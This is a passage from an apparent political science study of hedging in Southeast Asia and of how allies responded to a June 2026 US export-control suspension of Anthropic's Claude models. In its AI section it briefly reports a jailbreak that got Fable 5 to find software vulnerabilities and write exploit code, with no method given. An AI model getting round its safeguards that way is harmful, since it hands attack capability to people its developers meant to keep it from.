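Kuik's definition counts almost every state in Southeast Asia as hedging, which critics consider a defect. Haacke points out that most countries want both security and profit from the great powers, so it is unclear which of them would not be hedging. *Hedging and grand strategy in Southeast Asian foreign policy* (Jones and Jenne, 2022) argues that the term has become a residual category and that scholars overstate how strategic the supposed hedgers are. Kuik partly concedes that hedging is less strategic than scholars have claimed.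 In 2008 he called it a purposeful act, but by 2024 he thought it was very often instinctive, and he acknowledged that infighting and bureaucratic inertia had marred Malaysia's foreign policy.

Lim and Cooper, in *Reassessing Hedging* (2015), proposed a much narrower test. They counted only activities that require a state to make a trade-off in its security choices, which generally excludes trade and summit meetings. Under their test, a state hedges only if its signals leave it unclear how far it shares a great power's security interests. According to Haacke, they found four hedgers in Southeast Asia: Singapore, Indonesia, Myanmar and Brunei. They classed Malaysia as an "emerging partner" of the United States because it had a real territorial dispute with China and was sending weak but growing signals of alignment with Washington.

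Haacke distinguishes hedging from ordinary diplomacy by its purpose. In his view, a government that seeks more trading partners or better relations with everyone is hedging only if it aims to reduce a security risk. He separates risks, which might cause harm later, from threats, which a government already faces and answers by balancing or bandwagoning. To tell whether a state is hedging, he looks at how its leaders describe the danger, whether new forces and exercises prepare for a fight with a particular enemy, and whether the state has left open what it would do if the danger grew.

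In a 2024 article, the political scientist Hunter Marston gave a neoclassical realist account of hedging, like Schweller's account of the 1930s. In his 2025 commentary, he identifies hedging by four activities: strengthening the armed forces, adding strategic partners, raising concerns in international forums, and deepening ties with a potential threat in order to restrain it.

The table applies each definition to Malaysia's military exercises with the United States.

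| Definition | What matters | Verdict on the exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Kuik | Whether other measures offset them | Part of a hedge, because Malaysia also courts China and buys Chinese ships |
| Lim and Cooper | Whether they leave Malaysia's security alignment ambiguous | Not hedging, if they add to growing signals of alignment with Washington |
| Haacke | Whether they manage a risk or prepare for a known threat | Hedging, because Malaysia's preparations are limited and its choice in a crisis is unclear |
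| Marston | Whether military preparation goes with closer ties to China | Part of a hedge, though similar preparation without those ties could be balancing |

Kuik counts the railway as part of the hedge. Haacke leaves it out because he thinks Najib wanted it mainly to shore up his domestic standing during the scandal over the state investment fund 1MDB. Lim and Cooper's test would probably exclude it too. The same disagreement would arise if a state bought AI systems from both American and Chinese companies, because Lim and Cooper would ask whether the purchases affected its security alignment.

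Haacke's test is the most useful of the four for separating hedging from ordinary diplomacy, but its reliance on what leaders say is a problem in Malaysia. A former head of the country's foreign ministry described a deliberate policy of not viewing China as a threat, whether or not it was one. Mahathir gave the reason: "If you identify a country as your future enemy, it becomes your present enemy". A government that thinks this way will talk about risks rather than threats, even if its generals are preparing for a threat. Kuik adds in *Hedging as a Policy Without Pronouncement* that governments avoid announcing that they are hedging because the word signals distrust. Military plans and purchases are better evidence than speeches, and Haacke found that Malaysia's modest naval programme did not suggest balancing. Some of Malaysia's recent military spending was a response to armed intruders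 from the southern Philippines.

Singapore shows how much a country's classification depends on the definition of hedging. It was the only country classed as a hedger in every study from the 2010s that Haacke reviewed. Yet he concluded that by 2016 its leaders were treating China's conduct in the South China Sea as a threat to the country's survival, which under his definition suggests balancing rather than hedging.

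### Is the domestic explanation needed?

A simpler explanation is that a small state with no clear enemy has little reason to choose between two powers that are both useful to it. Kuik's account of when states hedge already includes most of this argument. His domestic mechanism is worth adding only if it explains something that the lack of a clear enemy does not.

The explanation from domestic needs adds little on why Malaysia refuses to choose between China and the United States in the first place. Malaysia has had four governments since 2018, led by different parties and relying on different mixtures of Malay and minority voters. If each government's domestic needs determined its policy on China, those policies should have differed more than they did. Kuik can reply that every Malaysian government needs growth and Malay support, but if those needs hardly vary, it is difficult to test their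 effect on policy by studying Malaysia alone.

The timing of diplomatic relations with China gives the domestic account somewhat better support. All the non-communist governments in Southeast Asia faced the British and American withdrawals, but Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand recognised Beijing in 1974 and 1975, while Indonesia and Singapore waited until 1990. Malaysia's government had lost ground in the 1969 election, ethnic violence had followed, and the government hoped that better relations with China would help restore stability. Thailand's new civilian government needed oil and growth. Singapore's delay is weaker evidence for the domestic account, because Singapore had promised to wait for Indonesia so that its neighbours would not see a mostly Chinese city as Beijing's outpost.

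The domestic political explanation is most convincing for the railway dispute. China did not become noticeably more dangerous between 2016 and 2018, but Malaysia elected a prime minister who had promised to review Najib's deals. The early secrecy about American military ties also suggests that the government was concerned about a domestic audience. Malaysia still regarded China as a long-term threat in 1984, so a wish to avoid offending Beijing is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Malaysia's reputation as a non-aligned country may also have mattered.

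Malaysia's behaviour during the war in Gaza does not clearly fit the theory that voters limit its military cooperation with the United States. The war greatly increased Malay anger at the United States after October 2023, so if the theory were right, the government should have reduced the cooperation or hidden it more carefully. Instead, it pursued the defence memorandum in 2024 and signed it openly in 2025. Kuik notes that Malaysia had come to look too close to China by then, which would be a foreign policy reason for the memorandum rather than an electoral one.

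The theory may also explain too much. It can explain signing the railway contract as a way to gain legitimacy through growth, and suspending it as a way to gain legitimacy by defending sovereignty or keeping an election promise. To avoid this, a researcher would need to use polls, budgets or cabinet papers to establish which source of authority the government most feared losing before it acted. A good test would be a Chinese offer of a large investment if Malaysia stopped drilling, because the government would have to choose between growth and sovereignty without facing a new military threat. A Chinese attack on a gas platform would not settle whether the theory is right, because Malaysia would then have a clear enemy and its government would also be losing revenue and face.

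## The Philippines and Vietnam: how leaders and ruling parties change the response to China

Malaysia's policy on China changed little under four governments. The Philippines has changed course under three presidents in a row while disputing the same reefs with China, so it is a better case for studying the effect of a leader. A 1951 treaty also commits the United States to defend the Philippines, which gives a president who wants to balance against China an ally that Malaysia lacks.

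Vietnam has no such treaty, and a single party has governed the whole country since 1975. Its leaders worry more about revolt and foreign subversion than about elections, so Vietnam is a useful case of regime vulnerability.

### Three presidents

Benigno Aquino III became president in June 2010 and at first sought good relations with China, going to Beijing in 2011 to ask for investment. In April 2012 the Philippine navy tried to arrest Chinese fishermen at Scarborough Shoal, a reef about 120 nautical miles from the main island of Luzon, and Chinese government ships intervened. After two months the Philippine ships left but the Chinese ships stayed, and China has controlled the shoal since. China also restricted imports of Philippine bananas. In January 2013 Aquino took China to an international tribunal, and in 2014 his government signed the Enhanced Defense Cooperation Agreement, which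 lets American forces use Philippine bases.

Something similar had happened in the 1990s. The Philippine Senate rejected a new treaty for the American bases in 1991, and the last US forces left the following year. China then occupied Mischief Reef. According to the Quincy Institute, the occupation made Manila rethink its relationship with Washington and sign the Visiting Forces Agreement in 1998. That agreement gives American troops the legal basis for being in the country, and the later agreement on bases would be hard to use without it.

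In July 2016 the tribunal ruled that China's claim to historic rights over most of the South China Sea had no legal basis. Rodrigo Duterte had become president less than two weeks earlier, and he set the ruling aside. In Beijing that October he announced his "separation" from the United States. China promised him about $24 billion in investment and loans, most of which later fell through or shrank. Within days of the visit, China let Filipino fishermen return to Scarborough Shoal.

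In February 2020 Duterte gave notice that he would end the Visiting Forces Agreement. A few weeks earlier, Washington had cancelled the visa of a senator who had led Duterte's war on drugs as police chief. The agreement would have lapsed that August, but in June the government postponed the termination, as RANE's *The Philippines Takes a Tougher Approach to Its South China Sea Claims* (2020) records. Duterte postponed it twice more, then withdrew the notice in July 2021 after meeting the American defence secretary.

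Ferdinand Marcos Jr. succeeded Rodrigo Duterte in June 2022, with Duterte's daughter Sara as vice president. Many observers expected Marcos to stay friendly with Beijing, and he visited Xi Jinping in January 2023. In February he gave American forces access to four more bases, bringing the total to nine. Three of the four are in northern Luzon, not far from Taiwan.

The alliance has grown since then. The US Army brought Typhon missile launchers, which can hit targets in mainland China, to Luzon for an exercise in 2024 and left them there. In February 2026 the two governments promised further deployments of missiles and drones (Newsbeast, *Συναγερμός στην Κίνα*). More than 17,000 troops took part in that April's annual exercise (Boursorama, *A Manille, Trump loue l'alliance avec les Philippines avant l'Apec*, 2026). In November, Manila signed a defence agreement with Australia that the Philippine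 defence secretary said would strengthen deterrence against China (Deutschlandfunk, *Australien und Philippinen vereinbaren stärkere militärische Zusammenarbeit*, 2026). Days later, Trump met Marcos in Manila, mentioned more than $5 billion in approved arms sales and said the alliance had "never been better". Marcos replied that he also hoped to work with the United States on "superintelligence" (SunStar, *Trump unfazed by WPS tensions, says US-PH alliance has never been stronger*, 2026).

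None of this has stopped the clashes at sea. In July 2026 the Philippines said that Chinese coastguards had hit one of its sailors on the head with a wooden baton. In September it accused China of ramming a boat and obstructing supplies to its soldiers at Second Thomas Shoal. *Rift deepens between the Philippines, China over South China Sea* (The Straits Times, 2026) lists all three incidents in a timeline, which also shows that Manila and Beijing had resumed talks on energy cooperation by late March. Marcos had declared an energy emergency that month, after war in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz. He is balancing against China but still cooperates with it when he needs to.

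### What the timing says about the causes

If the president's own views drive policy, it should change soon after an inauguration, whatever China is doing. If Chinese conduct drives it, changes should follow incidents at sea. The table applies the same reasoning to public opinion and the armed forces.

| Explanation | When policy should change | Best evidence | Worst evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president's views | Soon after an inauguration | Duterte's turn to China in 2016 | His return to the alliance in 2021, late in his term |
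| Chinese conduct | After serious incidents | The tribunal case, after the loss of Scarborough Shoal | 2016, when China still held the shoal |
| Public opinion | After opinion shifts, or before elections | The backlash in Duterte's later years | 2016, when most Filipinos already preferred the United States |
| The armed forces' preferences | Rarely, since officers resist any break with the alliance | Exercises and arms purchases that continued under Duterte | The 2020 notice |

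The turn of 2016 is hard to explain without Duterte. World Politics Review's *Marcos' All-In Bet on the U.S.* attributes it at least partly to his personal hostility towards Washington, because Filipinos generally had warm views of the United States. Philippine institutions also gave him room to act on that hostility. Velasco and Song (2023), in *Nexus of Strong Presidentialism and Philippine Foreign Policy*, argue that domestic factors filter pressure from abroad and leave the president considerable discretion. But China let the fishermen back after Duterte had changed course, so its conduct depends partly on who is president. Comparisons of presidents therefore cannot hold Chinese conduct fully constant.

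Another domestic explanation is that presidents gain by reversing their predecessor's China policy, since this discredits the predecessor's allies. It fits Duterte, who was hostile to Aquino's circle, but it fits Aquino less well. Aquino prosecuted his predecessor, whose government had signed Chinese contracts tainted by corruption, yet he still went to Beijing to seek investment. Marcos ran on a joint ticket with a Duterte, and he opened the bases before the two families broke openly. By May 2025, The Diplomat's *How the Philippines' Domestic Drama Impacts China-US Competition* (2025) described their domestic rivalry as having become a contest over which superpower to side with. The order of events suggests that the feud hardened Marcos's policy more than it caused it, though the families may have distrusted each other in private from the start.

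China's conduct explains why the Philippines returned to its alliance with the United States better than why it turned away. China showed little restraint in response to Duterte's friendliness. Chinese ships surrounded Philippine-held Thitu Island in 2019 and used water cannon to block a supply mission in 2021, according to Chatham House's *The Marcos–Duterte feud is undermining Philippine security in the South China Sea* (2025). In March 2021 the Philippine defence secretary, Delfin Lorenzana, reported some 220 Chinese fishing vessels lined up at Whitsun Reef, inside the country's exclusive economic zone. Duterte restored the Visiting Forces Agreement four months later. That November, RAND's *Duterte's Dalliance with China Is Over* (2021) declared his experiment with China finished. In April 2022, with Duterte still in office, nearly 9,000 troops took part in the annual exercise with the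 Americans. Much of the shift usually credited to Marcos had therefore begun before his election. The Lowy Institute's *Reset in US–Philippines relations tells of yet another China fumble* treats Marcos's decision on the bases as an evolution of Duterte's policy, one that China's behaviour had forced.

The Centre for Independent Studies (2021) also describes a clash between Philippine officials who favoured appeasing China and a military and defence department that wanted to constrain it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Duterte's Ingratiating Approach to China Has Been a Bust*, security officials probably persuaded Duterte to buy a supersonic cruise missile that could deter Chinese ships. But they could not stop him from giving notice in 2020 that he would end the Visiting Forces Agreement with the United States.

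Nobody has established why he changed his mind. Lorenzana told reporters he did not know the reason but that the foreign ministry and the ambassador in Washington had worked for the reversal (PTV News' *VFA with US to stay as Duterte cancels termination order*). Duterte said a few days later that he had made the concession in gratitude for American vaccines. The ships at Whitsun Reef, the lobbying and the vaccines all came in the same few months, so the timing alone does not show which of them influenced him.

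Public opinion probably made it harder for Duterte to embrace China. AMTI's *Duterte and the Philippines' Contested Foreign Policy* lists opposition to his China policy from the defence establishment, senior politicians, the media and the wider public. But Filipinos distrusted China both when he embraced it and when he drew back. Because that distrust stayed much the same, it cannot by itself explain why his policy changed, though it may help explain why the embrace did not last.

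### Vietnam's Communist Party

Vietnam shares a long land border with China, fought a war against it in 1979, and claims some of the same islands. It has moved towards the United States more slowly than the Philippines and has never come close to an alliance.

*How regime legitimation influences Vietnam's strategy toward US–China strategic rivalry* (Phan and Ho, 2022) traces this caution to the Communist Party's need to justify its rule. Since its market reforms of 1986, the party has done this mainly through economic growth, which requires trade with China. In 2019 China supplied 30 per cent of Vietnam's imports, but these sales made up only 3.9 per cent of China's exports. A Vietnamese official estimated in 2014 that losing the trade could shrink the economy by up to 10 per cent. The party also presents itself as the defender of the nation's territory, so it looks bad when Chinese ships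 enter Vietnamese waters unopposed. Its fear of "peaceful evolution", the party's term for a Western-backed change to multiparty democracy, limits how far it trusts the United States.

Vietnam's "four nos" suit a party in that position. Vietnam promises not to join military alliances, side with one country against another, let foreign countries use its territory for bases or against others, or use or threaten force. The last promise was new in the 2019 defence white paper, which also says that, depending on circumstances, Vietnam will consider "necessary, appropriate" military relations with other countries. Phan and Ho read this clause as a hint that China could push Hanoi closer to Washington. Even without the clause, the promises leave considerable room for military cooperation. Vietnam has bought six Russian submarines and received visits from American aircraft carriers without breaking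 any of the four promises.

The party's problem was clearest in 2014. Relations with China had been calm since mid-2013, according to Amer (2015), but on 2 May a Chinese state company sent a huge drilling rig, HD-981, into disputed waters near the Paracel Islands. Vietnamese and Chinese ships rammed one another around the rig. The Vietnamese authorities, who normally suppress demonstrations, seemed to give the public's anger a "green light", as The Vietnamese's *The 2014 Anti-China Protests* (2026) puts it. The protests soon became riots involving as many as 20,000 people, according to *Blue Pawn, Red Pawn and the Communist Party of Vietnam*. Rioters burned factories, many of them Taiwanese-owned, and killed several Chinese workers. The police then broke up the protests, and the prime minister, Nguyen Tan Dung, warned against extremists who harmed the country's interests and image. China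 withdrew the rig in mid-July.

Vietnam talked about taking China to court, as Aquino had done, but never did. Still, the political scientist Alexander Vuving, cited by Phan and Ho, thinks the crisis finally convinced Vietnam's Communist Party that China was a bigger danger than the United States. The old guard that had wanted an alliance with Beijing lost influence. In July 2015 Nguyen Phu Trong became the first leader of the party to visit the White House.

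Anti-Chinese feeling has since affected economic policy too. In 2018 the National Assembly shelved a bill that would have let foreigners lease land for up to 99 years, because protesters believed Chinese investors would benefit. In 2021 Vietnam was the last country in Southeast Asia to accept a Chinese Covid vaccine, and its citizens much preferred American ones. The government allowed a large purchase from China that July, when infections were rising and other supplies had run short. Public hostility delayed the purchase but did not prevent it once lives and the party's reputation for competence were at stake.

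In September 2023, Vietnam raised its ties with the United States two levels to a "comprehensive strategic partnership", its highest diplomatic rank, which China had held since 2008. It then upgraded its ties with Japan, and in December, when Xi visited Hanoi, it agreed to join China in building a "community with a shared future", a phrase it had long avoided. This sequence is better evidence of hedging than Malaysia's week of summits in 2025, because Vietnam had refused both the American and the Chinese requests for years before granting them within three months of each other.

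Vietnam's refusal to join an alliance against China is weak evidence of the Communist Party's influence, because a non-communist government in Hanoi would probably also avoid allying against a neighbour that could invade by land. Its treatment of the United States is stronger evidence. The US-Vietnam joint statements of 2015 and 2023 both promised respect for each other's political systems, a promise that a government worried only about Chinese ships would hardly need. In July 2023, two months before the two countries upgraded their relations, the Politburo secretly ordered officials to guard against foreign subversion through trade, aid and civil society, according to a directive that the human rights group Project88 published the following year.

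Vietnam has armed itself even though its ruling party fears for the regime. Schweller's account of vulnerable governments might suggest that such fear would prevent this, but the party can conscript soldiers and pay for submarines. Its insecurity has more effect on whom it works with and how much protest it allows than on whether it arms.

Individual leaders seem to matter less in Hanoi than in Manila. Phan, in *Nguyen Phu Trong's Foreign Policy Legacy*, gives Trong much of the credit for Vietnam's relations with the great powers. But after Trong died in July 2024, his successor, To Lam, kept the four nos, and visited China in August and the United States in September.

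### What the region's elites say

*The State of Southeast Asia*, published in April 2026, is the newest large survey of elite opinion in the region. Lin, Martinus and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,008 people from all 11 ASEAN countries for the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, online from 5 January to 20 February. About 43 per cent worked in the private sector, 21 per cent in government and 20 per cent in universities and research.

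The best-known question is which power ASEAN should choose if it "were forced to align itself with one of the strategic rivals". The table shows the percentage of respondents in selected countries who chose China. The other respondents chose the United States.

| Respondents from | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 72.2 | 80.1 |
| Malaysia | 70.8 | 68.0 |
| Singapore | 47.1 | 66.3 |
| Vietnam | 26.5 | 40.8 |
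| Cambodia | 43.0 | 39.0 |
| Philippines | 13.6 | 23.2 |
| ASEAN average | 47.7 | 52.0 |

The average weights every country equally, so Timor-Leste's fewer than 70 respondents count as much as Singapore's 246. Timor-Leste entered the average only this year. Without it, China's share would have been 51.4 per cent, still a majority. Joanne Lin, who co-wrote the survey, suggests in Fulcrum's *A Harder Balance to Keep in Southeast Asia* (2026) that the swing may reflect discomfort with American unpredictability on trade and doubts about Washington's commitment to international rules. Asialink's *When US leadership loses its sheen* warns against reading such a narrow margin as a turn towards Beijing.

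Lin and colleagues selected respondents for their education, occupation and knowledge of ASEAN, so their survey does not measure what whole populations think, and the usual margins of error do not apply. It also does not measure what governments do. The question was about ASEAN rather than the respondent's own country, and respondents had to make a choice that few wanted. In answer to another question, only 6.3 per cent said that ASEAN had to pick a side.

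Elite opinion in Cambodia does not match government policy. Respondents there chose the United States over China by 61% to 39%, but their government is one of China's closest partners and let China rebuild the country's main naval base. In Vietnam, support for choosing China rose by 14 points in a year without any comparable change in policy. The figures are a better guide to the opinions ministers hear than to what governments do. They suggest that Marcos has less elite support for his alliance with the United States than he had a year ago, though he still has a great deal.

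### Direction, timing and tone

All three Philippine presidents courted Beijing early in their terms and later moved closer to Washington. Aquino took about two years to change course, Duterte about five and Marcos a few months. This suggests that Chinese pressure sets the long-run direction of Philippine policy, while the president largely decides how quickly the country responds.

Five years is a long time, though, and Duterte's policy was more than a matter of tone. A Carnegie Endowment essay describes his foreign policy as "performance over substance", which is fair for most of his speeches but not for the 2020 notice, which had legal force. If he had let it run for another two months, Marcos would have had to negotiate a new agreement and get it through the Senate before he could make much use of the bases. Duterte alone came close to changing the direction of policy beyond his own term.

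The Philippines could break with the United States again. Marcos cannot stand for re-election in 2028, and Chatham House points out that Sara Duterte's popularity gives China an opportunity to turn Filipinos against the partnership. The armed forces would probably resist, as they did the first time.

Vietnam's rulers have less freedom to experiment, because they could lose trade, territory or their hold on power if they make a mistake with China. The ruling party's domestic fears affect when it buys a Chinese vaccine, how long it tolerates a protest march and what assurances it wants from Washington. But its refusal to side with either China or the United States has more to do with sharing a border with China than with those fears.

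## The June 2026 suspension of American AI models and how allies responded

China pressures the Philippines and Vietnam with ships, while an AI leader could pressure other countries by cutting off software they use over the internet. In June 2026 an American export-control order led the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from all customers worldwide, including those in allied countries, for nearly three weeks. Nothing suggests that Washington meant to coerce its allies, but they learned that it could do so quickly.

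### What the United States can withhold

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiled a worldwide list of AI supercomputers. In the spring of 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance on the list and China had 15 per cent. The list covered only a minority of the world's machines and is now old, but American companies have kept spending heavily. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about 725 billion dollars of capital spending for 2026. That is not far below the American defence budget, though some of the money goes on things other than AI and some on sites abroad.

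The leading models are American too. In late September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 points, the highest on the index kept by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI systems. The Chinese company Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its newest model, which it ranked above the other leading open-weight models. *The Moonshot* (Leicht 2026), an essay on AI policy, points out that Europe has neither a frontier laboratory nor the computing capacity to train a frontier model.

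Washington can withhold models, chips or cloud services, with different effects. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a customer within minutes. Chips that a customer already owns keep working, so an export ban mainly hurts those planning new data centres. If a cloud company closes a customer's account, the customer loses everything it was running there. That could include an open-weight model, although the customer could move it to other machines.

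The United States also depends on its allies. The Dutch company ASML dominates production of the machines that make advanced chips, including the chips American AI companies use.

### From 9 June to 1 July

Anthropic restricted the first Mythos model before the government did. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company initially gave it only to selected partners, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure important software. European allies pressed for access, and EU institutions demanded it openly. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that at first only a few countries, including Britain, could even run evaluations. By July, Stanciuc, citing Politico, was describing access for allies as Washington's decision.

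On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 used the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards and was available to anyone.

The order came three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes it as an export-control directive to suspend both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

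Anthropic named no statute and wrote only that the government had cited "national security authorities". The Commerce Department, which later lifted the controls, runs the main American export-control system for commercial technology. Its rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, and the department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. The June order appears to use both powers, though this is inferred from its form. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

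The government said it was concerned about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. It said a trusted partner had found one that gave Fable 5 the capabilities of Mythos, and CNN learned that the partner was Amazon (Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Anthropic disputed how serious this was. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it wrote that Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the exploit.

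Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and no independent group seems to have published a check of it. If the result is right, foreigners could get nearly everything the order kept from them from a Chinese company.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. By the end of the month Anthropic had trained a new safeguard that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though the safeguard also refused harmless requests more often. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model.

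### Why a security order hit allies

Writing in the days after the suspension, Leicht argued that the order had nothing to do with allies. He thought the administration was worried about domestic cybersecurity and used export controls because they were the most powerful tool quickly available. In his view, the rest of the world was so powerless that Washington could cut it off as "mere collateral damage of domestic U.S. policy". He thought that allies who protested had misunderstood this, because they assumed that an order so bad for them must somehow concern them.

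Leicht's account is compatible with the official one. The government may have acted because of a jailbreak, but foreigners were the target because of the legal tool it chose. The way the dispute ended also supports his account, since Washington asked Anthropic for better safeguards and closer cooperation, and the published settlement required nothing of allies.

Security concerns alone poorly explain the order's scope. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, but the order, as Anthropic described it, made no exception for British testers. An administration worried about hostile hackers had little reason to shut them out. Still, Leicht was not present for officials' discussions, so his claim that they did not seriously consider allies is a guess. American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, so nationality did matter in practice.

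Leicht concluded more broadly that no ally can rely on American frontier AI. That follows only if Washington stays this unpredictable and the best models give their owners a decisive advantage over countries that use slightly older ones. He acknowledged that critics, including himself, had doubted both premises. He still thought most countries would do best to build leverage and negotiate access, and he proposed a joint frontier project if that failed.

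### What allies did during the suspension

Within days, the European Commission was assessing the consequences, Agence Europe reported. The United Arab Emirates asked to be consulted. European demands for access to Mythos began before June and continued into July.

NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after Fable 5 came back. Stanciuc expected the argument about access to take place informally, with hardly a mention on the official agenda. Helen Popp, Estonia's cyber ambassador, told Politico that AI was changing the threats NATO faced and that allies could use any capability available to their adversaries if they moved first. She advised them to adopt the technology faster. Estonia borders Russia, which helps explain why it worried more about falling behind than about depending on an American supplier.

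European allies were also building their own defence AI. That may be the more important response in the long run, but they had started before the suspension.

### The EU joins Pax Silica

The EU's most concrete action during the suspension was to sign an American agreement, Pax Silica. The United States launched it in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips and data centres, and to reduce dependence on China. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official behind it, presented it as an alternative to "digital sovereignty", which he thought would lead countries to invest in duplicating what others already had (Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026)). A government that accepted his argument would have less reason to build its own AI industry.

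On 27 March EU governments failed to authorise talks on joining Pax Silica, the US-led chip alliance, and France would have voted no, according to Agence Europe's *Semiconductors*. The French delegation replied that seven other countries also wanted clarification and disliked the American refusal to negotiate (Agence Europe, *‘Pax Silica’ and semi-conductors*, 2026). France portrayed the initiative as little short of an attempt to colonise Europe, according to *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Germany, Italy and the Netherlands wanted the EU to join and present a united front to Washington. Greece, Finland and Sweden had already joined separately, which made staying out as a bloc less useful.

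The Commission won over the doubters with assurances described in Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*. The declaration would not be legally binding, and the EU would keep its own rules on exports and foreign investment. Washington had promised that Pax Silica would not replace the work of the G7. The Commission also intended to ask the United States to confirm that Europe could buy advanced chips without export restrictions. It considered this guaranteed by the August 2025 trade statement, in which the EU had agreed to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips.

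Many of these assurances were promises by the Commission to its own member states. The Commission still had to ask for the most valuable one, on chips. That assurance did not cover models, which Washington restricted nine days after the ambassadors gave their approval.

EU ambassadors approved accession to Pax Silica on 3 June, and ministers were due to adopt the decision on 8 June (Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US ‘Pax silica’ initiative* (2026)). Both dates fall before the directive, so the loss of access to Fable 5 was not the reason the EU decided to join. A Commission official travelled to the United States to sign on 23 June, while the suspension was still in force (Adnkronos' *EU, ‘Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today’* (2026)). The Commission could have delayed the signature in protest or asked for guarantees on models first, but it signed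 on schedule.

The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signature as a contribution to Europe's own "tech sovereignty". It mentions Chips Act 2.0, part of a package to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology. The Commission was due to present that package on 3 June, the day the ambassadors approved accession. The EU's approach is better described as joining the leader's group while trying to depend less on the leader than as hedging, because both steps concern the United States and neither improves Europe's relations with China.

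### Classifying the responses

Some of the allies' responses were bargaining, which means seeking better terms from a stronger power without trying to check it or to insure themselves through ties with its rival. The table classifies each response towards the United States as AI leader.

| Response | Classification | Evidence for it | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| European requests for Mythos | Bargaining, though weak | They asked for the product and are not known to have offered or threatened anything in return | Money for European models meant to limit American power would point to balancing |
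| The Emirati request to be consulted | Bargaining | It sought a say in American decisions | Moving sensitive work to Chinese systems as insurance would point to hedging |
| The Commission's assessment | None yet | A study commits nobody to anything | New budgets or purchasing rules that officials justified by the suspension |
| French resistance to Pax Silica | Bargaining | France dropped its opposition after assurances | Continued refusal, with a rival European group, would point to balancing |
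| EU accession to Pax Silica | Loose bandwagoning, after bargaining | It joined the leader's group and signed during the suspension | A matching technology agreement with China would point to hedging |

None of these responses balanced against the United States. Europe's most obvious way to do so would have been for ASML to delay machines or repairs until Washington gave guarantees on models. That would have been dangerous for the Dutch, who depend on American protection against Russia and on American parts for the machines.

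The entry for accession would be different if China were treated as the strong power, because Pax Silica is partly meant to slow China's rise in AI. The EU's signature would then count as external balancing against China, though only a mild form, since the declaration, unlike an alliance treaty, creates no obligations.

### A test of under three weeks

The controls lasted only 18 days, so the suspension is weak evidence of how allies would behave in a long one. No government can build a data centre or train a model in that time, and most could not have changed a budget. Anthropic also said from the start that it expected to restore access as soon as possible, which gave everyone a reason to wait.

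The loss was also small. Foreign customers had been using Fable 5 for three days before losing access, so few can have come to depend on it, and they could go back to the older models. Americans lost access too. An ally could reasonably treat the episode as a badly handled product recall. That would have been harder if American companies had kept the model while their European competitors lost it.

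A suspension would be a more informative test if it lasted for months, applied only to foreigners and included models that hospitals or banks already relied on. If allies still only asked for access, that would be much stronger evidence that they cannot or will not balance. The NATO model in which an ally spends more when it doubts its protector suggests that some allies would react, but only those that value the technology enough to pay for it alone.

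### Access since July

Washington has stayed involved in deciding who gets the newest models. Gold reported that before lifting the controls on Anthropic, the government had asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default. Anthropic promised American agencies earlier access to its most capable models and safeguards so they could test both before release. Its published commitments give allied governments no comparable role. When Fable 5 returned, the company was still coordinating with Washington over which foreign Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5.

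The newest restrictions concern chips and cloud services. On 15 November the Commerce Department released a rule to stop companies based in China and other "countries of concern" from accessing advanced American chips through data centres in third countries (Tseng (2026), in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). The rule also limits which customers allies' data centres can serve, though allies are not its target.

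The same day, the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Emirates, signed the San Francisco Declaration, which extends Pax Silica. They agreed to protect sensitive technologies together and to cooperate in enforcing each other's rules, according to the text reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The EU did not sign that day. Its members had complained of vague definitions, risks to their freedom to regulate and the term "superintelligence" (Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance*, 2026). On 16 November the Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands were expected to sign within days (Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e "dichiarazione di San Francisco"*), so the delay looks more like bargaining than refusal.

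Australia agreed to an AI dialogue with China days after signing the San Francisco Declaration, as The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'* notes. This is at most a slight hedge, since the talks are about safety and governance and Washington was discussing AI with Beijing too. Buying Chinese models for government work would be much stronger evidence of hedging. Australia might consider this because the declaration is not binding and does not guarantee its signatories access to American models.

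## Building AI capacity at home: the European Union, Japan and South Korea

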